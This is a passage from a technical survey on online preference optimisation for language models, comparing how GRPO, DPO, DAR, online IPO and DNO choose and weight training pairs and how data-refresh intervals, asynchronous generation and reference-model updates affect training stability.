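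The best and worst responses make a sensible training pair when there are four to choose from, but not when there are hundreds. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) sampled between 5 and 200 responses per UltraFeedback prompt, scored them with ArmoRM and trained four models on the best and the worst. More samples did not steadily improve the models, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct ended up worse.

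To find out why, they picked seven points in each prompt's distribution of 200 scores (the minimum, the maximum, the mean, and one and two standard deviations either side of the mean) and trained on each of the 21 possible pairings. The chosen response worked best near the top of the distribution, and the rejected response worked best at two standard deviations below the mean rather than at the minimum. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairing responses two standard deviations above and below the mean gave a length-corrected win rate of 48.2% on AlpacaEval 2, about 3 points more than pairing the maximum with the minimum. Pairs with small gaps in score did badly, with two standard deviations above the mean against one above giving 34.6%.

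The runs on the most extreme pairs had the lowest training loss, probably because the worst of 200 responses is so bad that the policy can already distinguish it from the preferred one and learns little from avoiding it.

For practical use, Xiao and colleagues recommend taking the best of all the samples as the chosen response and the worst of five random samples as the rejected one. They use the worst of five to approximate a score two standard deviations below the mean. But if scores are normally distributed, the worst of five is on average only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, and the worst of about 25 would be closer to two. The method still performed better with more samples, up to a point.

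Developers can recover some of the lost information about score gaps by dropping pairs with close scores. In *Direct Nash Optimization*, Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024) compared one epoch of offline DPO on all 63,000 UltraFeedback pairs with one epoch on the 42,000 whose scores differed by at least one point out of 10. The win rate was 9.6% with the full set and 11.6% with the smaller one. The exact threshold seems to matter less. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, raising the minimum gap from one to five points on a six-point scale cut the number of pairs from 149,000 to 1,800, but the length-corrected win rate varied by no more than 2.4 percentage points.

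### Using the scores themselves

The mean of the four scores is 5, so subtracting it gives advantages of +3, +1, 0 and −4. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which is 2.55 here:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage (*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, 2026) and keeps PPO's clipping. RLOO subtracts the mean reward of the other three responses from each response's reward, which gives +4, +1.33, 0 and −5.33. Each value is 4/3 of the difference between that response's reward and the mean of all four.

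Subtracting the mean is closer to pairwise training than it looks. Because the advantages sum to zero, one can rewrite the update as a sum over pairs:

$$\sum_i A_i \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_i \mid x) = \frac{1}{G} \sum_{i<j} (A_i - A_j)\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_i \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_j \mid x)\big]$$

The bracketed term is the direction of a DPO update on that pair, and the weight in front of it is the difference between the two advantages. The response that scored 8 is ahead of the others by 2, 3 and 7 points. These margins add up to 12, and dividing by the group size of four gives its advantage of 3. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) and *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) derive the same link for tasks where each answer is either right or wrong.

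The two methods still differ in how they weight a pair. DPO's weight shrinks as the implicit rewards come to agree with the label. GRPO's weight depends only on the scores, so GRPO keeps updating the policy as long as the policy still writes the worse response. GRPO's weight also depends on the rest of the group. If the policy had written only the responses scored 8 and 6, their advantages would be +1 and −1. In the group of four they are +1.18 and +0.39, so the two worse responses cause GRPO to reinforce the response scored 6 instead of discouraging it. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) uses a similar example to prove that GRPO is not equivalent to DPO, where the target for a pair never depends on other responses.

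Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences between nearly equal responses. Scores of 5.3, 5.1, 5.0 and 4.6 have a tenth of the spread of the original four scores but the same GRPO advantages. If gaps that small are mostly annotator noise, GRPO gives that noise as much weight as it gave the larger gaps.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, for right-or-wrong answers, a GRPO update equals the group's standard deviation times the contrast between the average correct and the average wrong response. Without the division by the standard deviation, as in the variant Dr. GRPO, the contrast is multiplied by the standard deviation squared. When half the answers are right, the multiplier is 0.5 with the division and 0.25 without it. When a tenth are right, it is 0.3 with the division and 0.09 without it. Dividing therefore gives hard prompts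 more influence relative to medium ones.

A group whose scores are all equal provides no learning signal. If a policy solves a problem with probability $p$, all $G$ responses in a group score the same with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. At a 10% success rate, that is 82% of pairs but only 19% of groups of 16. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a study in which GRPO with two responses per prompt matched GRPO with sixteen, and adds that small groups work best when the policy succeeds 30% to 70% of the time. The problem is milder in ordinary chat training, where scores out of 10 tie less often than right-or-wrong marks.

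### Direct Advantage Regression

DAR, the method of He and colleagues, also uses the scores but turns reinforcement learning into weighted fine-tuning. It starts from an objective with two KL penalties:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[A(x,y)\big] - \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_t)$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the sampling policy, which is the policy as it was when it generated the current batch. The first penalty is the familiar one that limits over-optimisation. The second keeps each step small, because the advantages come from the sampling policy's responses and become less reliable as the policy moves away from $\pi_t$. The strength of the second penalty is $\beta$, which has a different role in DPO.

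The solution follows in the same way as DPO's. Collecting the logarithms turns the objective into $-(\alpha+\beta)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$ plus a constant, where

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}}\; \pi_t(y \mid x)^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}\; \exp\!\left(\frac{A(x,y)}{\alpha+\beta}\right)$$

The best policy is a blend of the reference model and the sampling policy, with extra weight on responses with a high advantage. If $\beta$ is zero, it is the RLHF optimum from which DPO is derived. If $\alpha$ is zero, each round starts from the sampling policy, and no term draws the policy back towards the reference model.

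DPO uses its formula to get rid of the reward. DAR uses this one as a target to imitate, by minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$. That would be ordinary fine-tuning if one could sample responses from $\pi^*$. The available responses come from $\pi_t$, so each needs a weight of $\pi^*/\pi_t$ to correct for the difference. Leaving out $Z(x)$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DAR}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_t}\Big[\underbrace{\Big(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\Big)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}}}_{\text{regularisation weight}}\; \underbrace{\exp\!\Big(\frac{A(x,y)}{\alpha+\beta}\Big)}_{\text{advantage weight}}\; \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\Big]$$

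The advantage weight makes the policy imitate good responses more. The regularisation weight makes it imitate responses less if they have already become more likely than they were under the reference model. For example, if a response's log-probability has risen by 20 since the start of training and $\alpha$ is a tenth of the total, its regularisation weight is $e^{-2} \approx 0.14$.

He and colleagues drop $Z(x)$, arguing that a positive constant doesn't shift the optimum. But $Z(x)$ is constant only for a given prompt, so dropping it gives some prompts more influence than others. This may affect a real policy, though it wouldn't affect one that could fit every prompt perfectly.

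Each step of the algorithm goes as follows:

1. Sample four responses to each prompt from the current policy.
2. Have the annotator score them, and subtract the prompt's mean score.
3. Divide the advantages by their standard deviation over the whole batch. Prompts with nearly equal scores therefore keep small advantages, unlike in GRPO.
4. Multiply the two weights, and cut the product off at 20 to stop a few responses from dominating the update.
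5. Fine-tune on all the responses with these weights.

### What the weights do in practice

If the four example responses are the whole batch and the two penalty coefficients sum to 1, the regularisation weight is 1 at the first step. Only the advantage weight matters then, so the four weights are about 3.2, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.2.

All of these weights are positive, so DAR imitates poor responses less but never pushes them down directly, whereas DPO and GRPO do. Poor responses lose probability only because better ones gain it. Over many samples, the effect is much the same. If every response had the same weight, the updates on fresh samples would cancel on average, so the effect of a weight depends on how it compares with the mean, which is 1.5 here. The 1 and the 5 therefore both lose probability on average. On a single small batch, though, the policy can become more likely to repeat a bad response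 it happened to write.

The published settings produce a very different pattern. He and colleagues use a total penalty of 0.05 for the main experiments, and dividing by 0.05 before taking the exponential stretches the weights enormously:

| | Scored 8 | Scored 6 | Scored 5 | Scored 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised advantage | +1.18 | +0.39 | 0 | −1.57 |
| Weight with a total penalty of 1 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
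| Weight with a total penalty of 0.05 | 17 billion | 2,550 | 1 | about 0 |
| The same after clipping at 20 | 20 | 20 | 1 | about 0 |

At the first step, any response more than 0.15 standard deviations above average reaches the cap. With these settings, DAR is close to plain fine-tuning on every response that scores above average, and it loses most of the fine detail in the scores. The regularisation weight also has little effect on the top responses, because the product is still far above the cap of 20 after this weight is applied.

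These settings were the best of those tested on helpfulness. A total penalty of 0.1 lowered the win rate, as did clipping thresholds above and below 20. Raising $\alpha$'s share of the total penalty from 10% towards 80% shortened responses and lowered win rates. DAR still came close to its best result with a single response per prompt, where there is no group mean to subtract and the score itself replaces the advantage.

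### DAR against seven other methods

He and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B on summaries, helpfulness and harmlessness, with the much larger Qwen2-72B-Instruct as the annotator. It gave preferences to online DPO, IPO and SLiC, and scores to the other online methods. GPT-4-Turbo then compared the best version from each run with the reference model. The table gives the win rate, its spread over three seeds and the average length in characters:

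| Method | Summaries | Length | Helpfulness | Length | Harmlessness | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO, human labels | 67.2% ± 1.9 | 160 | 81.3% ± 0.9 | 275 | 77.9% ± 0.9 | 115 |
| Online DPO | 78.5% ± 1.5 | 207 | 89.8% ± 0.6 | 654 | 83.6% ± 0.7 | 45 |
| Online IPO | 76.3% ± 0.2 | 206 | 79.7% ± 1.2 | 649 | 84.9% ± 0.3 | 43 |
| Online SLiC | 78.3% ± 1.0 | 207 | 90.9% ± 0.2 | 667 | 84.0% ± 0.9 | 44 |
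| RLOO | 80.2% ± 0.4 | 162 | 88.3% ± 0.3 | 379 | 84.6% ± 1.1 | 49 |
| PPO | 65.9% ± 5.2 | 146 | 72.9% ± 1.8 | 185 | 82.2% ± 0.5 | 29 |
| Best-of-four fine-tuning | 98.1% ± 0.5 | 409 | 88.3% ± 0.7 | 502 | 84.4% ± 0.5 | 51 |
| DAR | 98.3% ± 0.6 | 250 | 92.7% ± 1.1 | 362 | 85.8% ± 0.4 | 51 |

DAR had the highest win rate on all three tasks. Its advantage on helpfulness is the most convincing, because it beat online DPO and SLiC with responses little more than half as long as theirs.

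DAR leads best-of-four fine-tuning by only 0.2 points on summaries, 1.5 on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness. The summary gap is well within the spread over seeds, although DAR's summaries were much shorter. Some of the lead may come from extra training, because DAR made four updates per batch of new responses and fine-tuning made only one. A developer who already has SFT code could reasonably try best-of-N fine-tuning first.

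The jump in win rate from about 80% to 98% on summaries is odd, since RLOO was trained on the same kind of scores. The two methods that reached 98% also produced the longest summaries, and the win rates don't account for length.

Some of the other methods ran with unfavourable settings. He et al. say they couldn't get good results from PPO, and refer readers to studies that did. Their online IPO used a $\beta$ of 0.1, which made its target gap ten times as wide as with the 1.0 that Guo et al. chose. That may be why it fell so far behind on helpfulness. The three preference-based methods also had half the learning rate of DAR and RLOO, which weakens the evidence that scores reduce the number of annotations needed.

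The differences between methods almost disappear when the annotator is a strong reward model. On MT-Bench, a ten-point chat benchmark, the policy started at 8.40 and reached 8.53 with DAR, 8.50 with RLOO and 8.42 with best-of-four fine-tuning. The spread over seeds was about 0.07 for both DAR and RLOO.

### When no score fits the preferences

Every method so far gives each response a single score, or assumes that one exists. Suppose three equally large groups of raters rank responses A, B and C in these orders:

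- A, B, C
- B, C, A
- C, A, B

Even if each rater is consistent, two thirds of them can prefer response A to response B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. Scoring each response with a single number cannot reproduce this cycle.

Suppose most raters prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A, with equal majorities. If the dataset compares each pair equally often, a reward model would give all three responses the same score and predict a tie every time. Otherwise, the result depends on which pairs the dataset contains. If it has only A against B and B against C, the reward model ranks A first and C last, and the policy learns to write A, even though most raters prefer C.

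Language-model annotators produce cycles too. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found cycles in GPT-4-Turbo's judgments, mostly when the compared models were close in quality, and more in those of the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found fewer with GPT-4o than with Llama-3.1-8B. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) notes that cycles are very common when the alternatives are nearly equal, as they usually are in online training.

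It is less clear whether these cycles are worth learning from. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains them as a mixture of several coherent orderings in one model, much like the three groups of raters. But weaker judges produce more cycles, which suggests that many are just errors. A single score has the advantage of averaging those errors away.

### Online IPO as self-play

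If no response is best, training needs a different goal. One option is to treat training as a game between two policies, each trying to write the response the annotator prefers. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing its own policy. In the example, both players write A, B and C equally often at equilibrium. No other policy beats this mixture more than half the time, whereas a policy that always writes A loses to C two times out of three.

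Self-play looks for this equilibrium by having the policy compete with itself. Suppose the policy writes A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each. Against a fresh sample from this policy, A wins 50% of the time, B 43% and C 57%, so training makes C more common. B then wins more often and becomes more common, which in turn favours A. Without damping, the policy can circle the equilibrium instead of settling there.

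Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, prove that online IPO is a form of self-play. Offline IPO looks for the policy with the highest win rate against a fixed opponent $\mu$, the source of the dataset's responses, minus a KL penalty. Its solution is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{P(y \succ \mu \mid x)}{\beta}\right)$$

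where $P(y \succ \mu \mid x)$ is the chance that $y$ beats a response from $\mu$. In online training both responses come from the current policy, so $\pi$ takes the place of $\mu$ and appears on both sides. A policy that satisfies this equation is the best reply to itself, which makes it the Nash equilibrium of the game with a KL penalty for each player.

The individual updates match as well. Averaged over pairs and labels, the online IPO update moves the policy in the direction

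$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y \mid x) \left(P(y \succ \pi \mid x) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

which is the gradient for a player who faces a copy of itself. The first term in the round brackets rewards responses that beat the policy's usual ones, and the second pulls the policy back towards the reference model. The squared error in the IPO loss produces both terms.

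Online DPO has no such general guarantee, although in this symmetrical example it would also settle at the equal mixture if the reference model were that mixture. The two losses differ even when the preferences contain no cycle. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and one wins two thirds of the time, DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ settles at odds of $2^{10}$, or about 1,000 to 1, in favour of the better one. Online IPO settles at about 5 to 1. Calandriello and colleagues prove that with two responses, the two losses have the same solution only if each response wins half the time.

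### What online IPO gained

Calandriello and colleagues compared six online methods on news summaries, with a policy of 770 million parameters and PaLM 2 as the judge. They trained each method with three seeds and compared every seed with every other on 2,000 prompts. One of the six, Nash-MD, is a reinforcement learning method that also searches for an equilibrium. IPO-MD, their own version of online IPO, samples from a blend of the policy and the reference model.

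| Opponent | Online IPO's win rate | IPO-MD's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 60.8% ± 3.8 | 60.0% ± 2.8 |
| Online SLiC | 60.8% ± 2.5 | 59.4% ± 2.0 |
| Nash-MD | 62.1% ± 3.0 | 60.8% ± 2.6 |
| Reinforcement learning with a reward model | 79.1% ± 1.2 | 77.8% ± 0.4 |

Online IPO and IPO-MD performed about equally well, and both clearly beat the other methods. But this result provides little evidence about cycles. IPO-MD and Nash-MD have the same equilibrium when they use the same blend, yet IPO-MD won about 61% of their comparisons, so the difference must come largely from how well each method learns. Calandriello and colleagues point out that IPO learns from both responses in a pair while Nash-MD learns from only one, which can make IPO's updates less noisy.

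The result also hasn't held in other experiments. In the comparison by He and colleagues, online IPO was about level with online DPO on two tasks and 10 points behind on the third, though probably with a poor choice of $\beta$.

### Direct Nash Optimization

Rosset and colleagues aim for the same kind of equilibrium in large batches. In each round of Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), a response's reward is its win rate against the current policy's own samples, and the next policy is

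$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\, e^{r_t(x,y)/\eta}, \qquad r_t(x,y) = P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x)$$

where a larger $\eta$ means a smaller step. Each response still gets one number, but the number changes from round to round as the policy changes, so DNO can follow a cycle that a fixed reward can't represent. If every round is exact, the new policy beats the old one at least half the time. The guarantee of reaching the equilibrium applies to the average of the policies from all rounds, which nobody would deploy.

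DNO fits the next policy with the DPO loss, using the current policy as the reference model and $\sigma\big(r_t(x,y_1) - r_t(x,y_2)\big)$ as a soft label. Because the win rates $r_t$ lie between 0 and 1, this label cannot exceed $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$.

The version that Rosset and colleagues ran is much simpler. GPT-4-Turbo scores five responses from the policy and one of its own on a six-point scale. Responses with at least 5 points are chosen, and those at least 2 points lower are rejected. When the policy wrote the chosen response, a gap of 1 point is enough. They then train the policy on these pairs using ordinary DPO with hard labels. This is iterative DPO with a stronger model's responses added to the policy's own. Because the scores come from a fixed list of criteria rather than win rates against the current policy, the method loses most of its connection with cyclic preferences.

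Three rounds of training on UltraFeedback raised a 7-billion-parameter model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 10.8% to 22.6%, while offline DPO reached 19.5%. Pooling and shuffling the pairs from all three rounds, then training again from the starting model, gave 18.6%, a result similar to that of Tang and colleagues' shuffling experiment. A run with ten times as many prompts and six rounds reached 33.1%. The three-round run had side effects on response length, which rose from an average of 162 words to 671 after the first round and then fell to 361, and on grade-school mathematics, where accuracy had fallen from 63.5% to 54.2% by the end.

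*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* reports an independent reimplementation with GPT-4o as the annotator. Over three rounds, the length-corrected win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 6.8% to 18.4% for Mistral 7B. Offline DPO reached 37.0% for Llama and 7.1% for Mistral. Each result comes from a single run. GPT-4o also supplied the extra responses and judged the results, so the models may partly have learned to write like their judge. Mistral's responses grew to more than five times their original length.

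The ablations suggest that the gain had little to do with game theory. In separate runs on Llama, the full method reached 43.9%. Without GPT-4o's responses it reached 37.0%, the same as offline DPO. Always marking GPT-4o's response as chosen gave 35.2%, probably because the policy's own response was sometimes better. None of the experiments tested cyclic preferences.

Before choosing a method because it handles cycles, a developer can check whether the annotator produces any that matter. The developer can sample three responses from the policy for each of a few hundred prompts and have the annotator compare all three pairs in both orders. An annotator that picked winners at random would produce a cycle for about a quarter of the prompts, because two of the eight possible sets of results are cycles. The developer can then repeat the comparisons for the prompts that gave a cycle. Cycles that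 disappear were noise, which is simpler to reduce by averaging several labels than by changing the loss. Those that remain are worth reading, because a consistent bias in the annotator can also produce them.

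## How often to refresh the data, and how to keep training stable

In OAIF, the policy generates new responses for every update, whereas in iterative DPO hundreds of updates can pass before it generates more. Lanchantin and colleagues, at Meta, tested the range between these two by varying $s$, the number of updates between refreshes of the generating model. A refresh copies the latest policy's weights to the machines that generate the responses. With less frequent refreshes, an older version of the policy generates the responses, but the run needs just as many responses and labels because each update still trains on a new batch.

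### From every step to never

All the runs started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For mathematics, a program compared each final answer with the known answer. DPO trained on one randomly chosen correct response and one incorrect response, and skipped any problem that the model always got right or always got wrong. For chat, the prompts were 1,000 real user requests from WildChat. A reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored the responses, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones formed the pair.

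The table gives accuracy for the two mathematics tests, length-corrected win rates for AlpacaEval 2 and scores for Arena-Hard. The name in brackets is the judge.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 (GPT-4-1106) | AlpacaEval 2 (GPT-4o) | Arena-Hard (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
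| DPO, $s = 100$ | 58.9 | 39.3 | unstable | unstable | unstable |
| DPO, $s = 10$ | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, $s = 5$ | – | – | 78.7 | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| DPO, $s = 1$ | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO, $s = 1$ | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Two column headings in the paper's chat results seem to be swapped, so the GPT-4o figures for AlpacaEval 2 come from a later table in the same paper.

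On mathematics, offline DPO improved the model a little over half as much as online DPO did. Refreshing the data every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing it at every update, to within the standard errors of 1 to 2 points on Math500. These standard errors come from sampling answers repeatedly, so they don't measure how much results would differ between training runs.

The chat results favour frequent refreshing a little more. On AlpacaEval 2, $s = 10$ was almost level with $s = 1$. On Arena-Hard, it was 7 points behind with GPT-4o as the judge, but the gap was under a point with GPT-4-1106.

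The instability at $s = 100$ doesn't prove that chat training always needs frequent refreshes. With 32 prompts per batch, the policy went through all 1,000 prompts about three times before each refresh. The chat runs also used a $\beta$ of 0.01, a tenth of the value used for mathematics, so the penalty for moving away from the reference model was much weaker.

The mathematics runs also differed in updating the reference model at every refresh, whereas the chat runs kept it fixed. Updating it at every refresh with $s = 1$ makes it identical to the policy before each training step. Every step is then like the first step of an ordinary DPO run, with each pair weighted 0.5 and nothing pulling the policy back towards the starting model. The step just contrasts a correct answer with a wrong one. GRPO does much the same with averages over a group, which may be why the two methods gave such similar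 results on mathematics.

### Where the time goes

In a fully online run, generation and training take turns, so the hardware for one sits idle while the other runs. Lambert explains that long responses make this worse, because one answer that needs far more text or tool calls than the rest can leave most of the computing power idle until it finishes. With $s = 100$, the generating machines can produce 100 batches in parallel without waiting for new weights.

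Asynchronous training applies the same idea at a smaller scale. While the trainer updates the policy on one batch, the generator produces the next one using slightly old weights. If generation takes $g$ seconds per step and training takes $t$, the time per step falls from $g + t$ to the larger of the two, so overlapping them can at most double the speed.

Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous RLHF*, measured the gain for online DPO with responses that were one update old:

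| Task and model | Synchronous | Asynchronous | Result, synchronous | Result, asynchronous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, Llama 3.1 8B | 230 minutes | 142 minutes | 57.2% win rate | 57.2% win rate |
| Grade-school mathematics, Rho-1B | 218 minutes | 129 minutes | 52.2% accuracy | 52.6% accuracy |

The paper describes the chat run as 38% faster and the mathematics run as 68% faster, but the first figure is a reduction in time and the second is an increase in speed. When both are measured as increases in speed, the figures are 62% and 69%.

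The full gain depends on generation and training taking about the same time. In a test with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, training took twice as long as generation, so the generating GPU was idle half the time. Noukhovitch and colleagues used the spare time to generate four responses per prompt and trained on the best and worst. This let them halve the number of updates, which made the run 2.5 times as fast as the synchronous one. When generation is slower than training, the trainer can instead make several updates on each batch. Both changes moved the policy further from the starting model for the same win rate, so they save time but increase the risk of over-optimisation.

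*ThunderSync* (2026) overlaps generation and training without using stale responses. The trainer starts computing gradients as soon as the first responses are ready, but waits for the whole batch before changing any weights. The speed-up can again approach a factor of two. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* instead trains on stale responses, using a loss designed for them. It reports speed-ups of four times or more on models of up to 7 billion parameters, with online DPO among the baselines.

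### How much staleness a loss can take

Noukhovitch and colleagues tested how old the responses can be by having a small Pythia model write $N$ batches of summaries at once and then updating it $N$ times, so $N$ plays the same role as $s$. Each run had 256 updates, with $N$ between 1 and 64.

PPO did best at $N = 1$, was nearly as good at 2 and then got steadily worse. Online DPO's performance fell much less, and it was the only method that still learned reasonably well at $N = 64$, where the whole run had just four rounds of generation. Fine-tuning on the better of two responses also did poorly as $N$ grew, so online DPO's advantage seems to come from contrasting the two responses rather than from sampling twice. Larger policies were less affected by old responses, but a larger reward model didn't help.

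Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stable Asynchrony* why methods such as GRPO have more trouble with stale data. These methods correct for staleness by weighting each response by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that wrote it. Small changes per token multiply over a long response, so a few responses can dominate an update and make it very noisy. DPO's weight on a pair cannot grow this way, because it always lies between zero and one.

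Other studies in 2026 found the same weakness in GRPO. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) raised the number of updates per batch of responses from 4 to 16 on Qwen3-8B-Base, and average accuracy fell for every algorithm it tested. In *GAC* (2026), GRPO collapsed completely when responses were 32 steps old.

Changing the loss or the update rule can prevent most of the damage from stale responses. *GAC*, which controls how closely gradients align, scored 53.7% on Qwen3-8B with responses 16 steps old, while GRPO scored 53.8% with fresh ones. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on responses refreshed every 128 updates. GRPO reached 39.0% accuracy, or 40.7% with a standard correction for staleness. A loss without staleness weights reached 46.4%, almost the same as it did with a refresh every 8 updates.

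*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) uses only four rounds of generation in 4,096 updates. But it reports results for the best version of the model from each run, chosen by its test benchmark scores, so a late collapse wouldn't affect the reported results.

### The refresh interval and the learning rate

An interval that works at one learning rate can fail at another. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, trained two small Llama models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, on mathematics with twelve combinations of refresh interval and learning rate. Both models gave the same pattern. The table shows the update at which the reward collapsed:

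| Updates between refreshes | Rate $10^{-6}$ | Rate $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | Rate $2 \times 10^{-7}$ | Rate $10^{-7}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | stable | stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Whether a run collapses depends on the refresh interval multiplied by the learning rate. Runs were stable when this product was at most $1.6 \times 10^{-6}$ and collapsed when it was $3.2 \times 10^{-6}$ or more. This makes sense because the Adam optimiser moves each parameter by very roughly the learning rate per update, so the product indicates how far the policy can move before the next refresh.

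Among the runs that collapsed, the timing depended only on the learning rate. Halving the rate doubled the time to collapse, so a run that is still improving after 150 updates may still collapse later. Song and colleagues could see a collapse only at a refresh, so the recorded times are coarse, and they ran most settings only once. Qwen3-8B followed the same rule at an interval of 16, but took twice as long to collapse at each learning rate.

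A developer who doubles the refresh interval should therefore expect to halve the learning rate. The policy may then need more updates to learn as much, so refreshing less often may not save time when training is already close to the stability limit.

DPO seems to have a much higher limit. Lanchantin and colleagues' run on mathematics was stable with $s = 100$ and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. The product of the two is $10^{-4}$, about 30 times the lowest value at which GRPO collapsed. The loss may not be the only reason for the stability, because the run also used an optimiser setting that makes updates smaller.

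### Larger models and long agent tasks

An agent working on a software problem may take hundreds of turns, and some attempts take far longer than others. Waiting for every attempt to finish wastes computing time. An asynchronous system avoids the wait, but the policy's weights can change several times during a single attempt, so different versions of the policy write different parts of it.

Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained the 30-billion-parameter model Qwen3-30B-A3B in this way. Standard GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps. To prevent this, they recorded each token's probability when the model generated it and compared that with its current probability. A token has no effect on the update if the ratio of the two falls outside a set range, which was 0.7 to 6 in the mathematics runs. PPO's usual clipping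 is looser because it limits changes in only one direction for each token.

GRPO with this filter was stable and scored 93.5% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, compared with 84.2% for standard GRPO before it collapsed. Hou and colleagues also replaced GRPO's groups with a single attempt per prompt, so that finished attempts didn't have to wait for slower ones. This method needs a value model to estimate how good each attempt is. It scored 97.3% on AIME 2025 and 29.8% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, where filtered GRPO scored 27.0%.

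Agent training for GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, used the same method. So asynchronous training can work at that scale, although this isn't a controlled comparison with training on fresh responses.

*RTPO* (2026) compares fresh and old responses on agent tasks. Its method trains the last turn of a task first and works backwards. With Qwen3-8B, refreshing the generating model after each stage gave 29.1% on GAIA, a test of research questions, while reusing the starting model's attempts gave 23.3%. These percentages match 30 and 24 correct answers out of 103, and a gap of six answers could be chance.

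If running the agent repeatedly is too expensive, offline DPO is an option. *OffSeeker* (2026) has the SFT version of a research agent attempt each task several times, and a strong language model scores the attempts. Pairing the two best attempts with the two worst gives up to four pairs per task, about 21,000 in all.

The stale-response experiments in these 2026 papers mostly concern GRPO and related methods. They don't test whether semi-online DPO remains as tolerant of stale responses with larger models or longer tasks.

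### Whether to update the reference model

Lanchantin and colleagues updated the reference model for mathematics and kept it fixed for chat. The choice matters more than it might seem. Suppose every round of DPO fits the same reward $r$ perfectly and then uses the new policy as the next reference model. After $k$ rounds, the policy is

$$\pi_k(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, e^{k\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

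Three rounds with $\beta = 0.1$ therefore allow as much movement as one round with $\beta \approx 0.033$. This helps if the reward is right and the original penalty was too strict. But if the annotator consistently overrates some kind of response, the effect of that error also grows with each round.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *BPO*, tested the benefit with Gemma-2B. They always used the model that wrote the responses as the reference model, and gave each method the same total number of pairs. These are win rates against human-written references:

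| Method | Reddit summaries | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 72.0% | 82.2% |
| Online DPO, fixed reference, new labels at every step | 77.2% | 90.6% |
| BPO, labels in two phases | 80.2% | 89.1% |
| BPO, new labels at every step | 89.5% | 93.5% |

Labelling in two phases while updating the reference model did about as well as labelling at every step with a fixed reference model. That would be very useful with human annotators, who can't label new pairs after every update. However, the same reward model labelled the pairs and scored the results, so some of the gain may be over-optimisation. Updating the reference model very often made training unstable. Xu and colleagues dealt with this by training five sets of LoRA weights, which are small additions to a frozen model, and merging them at the end.

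Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, found that updating the reference model can help even in offline training. They either replaced it every $\tau$ updates or moved it part of the way towards the policy after each one:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{ref}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$$

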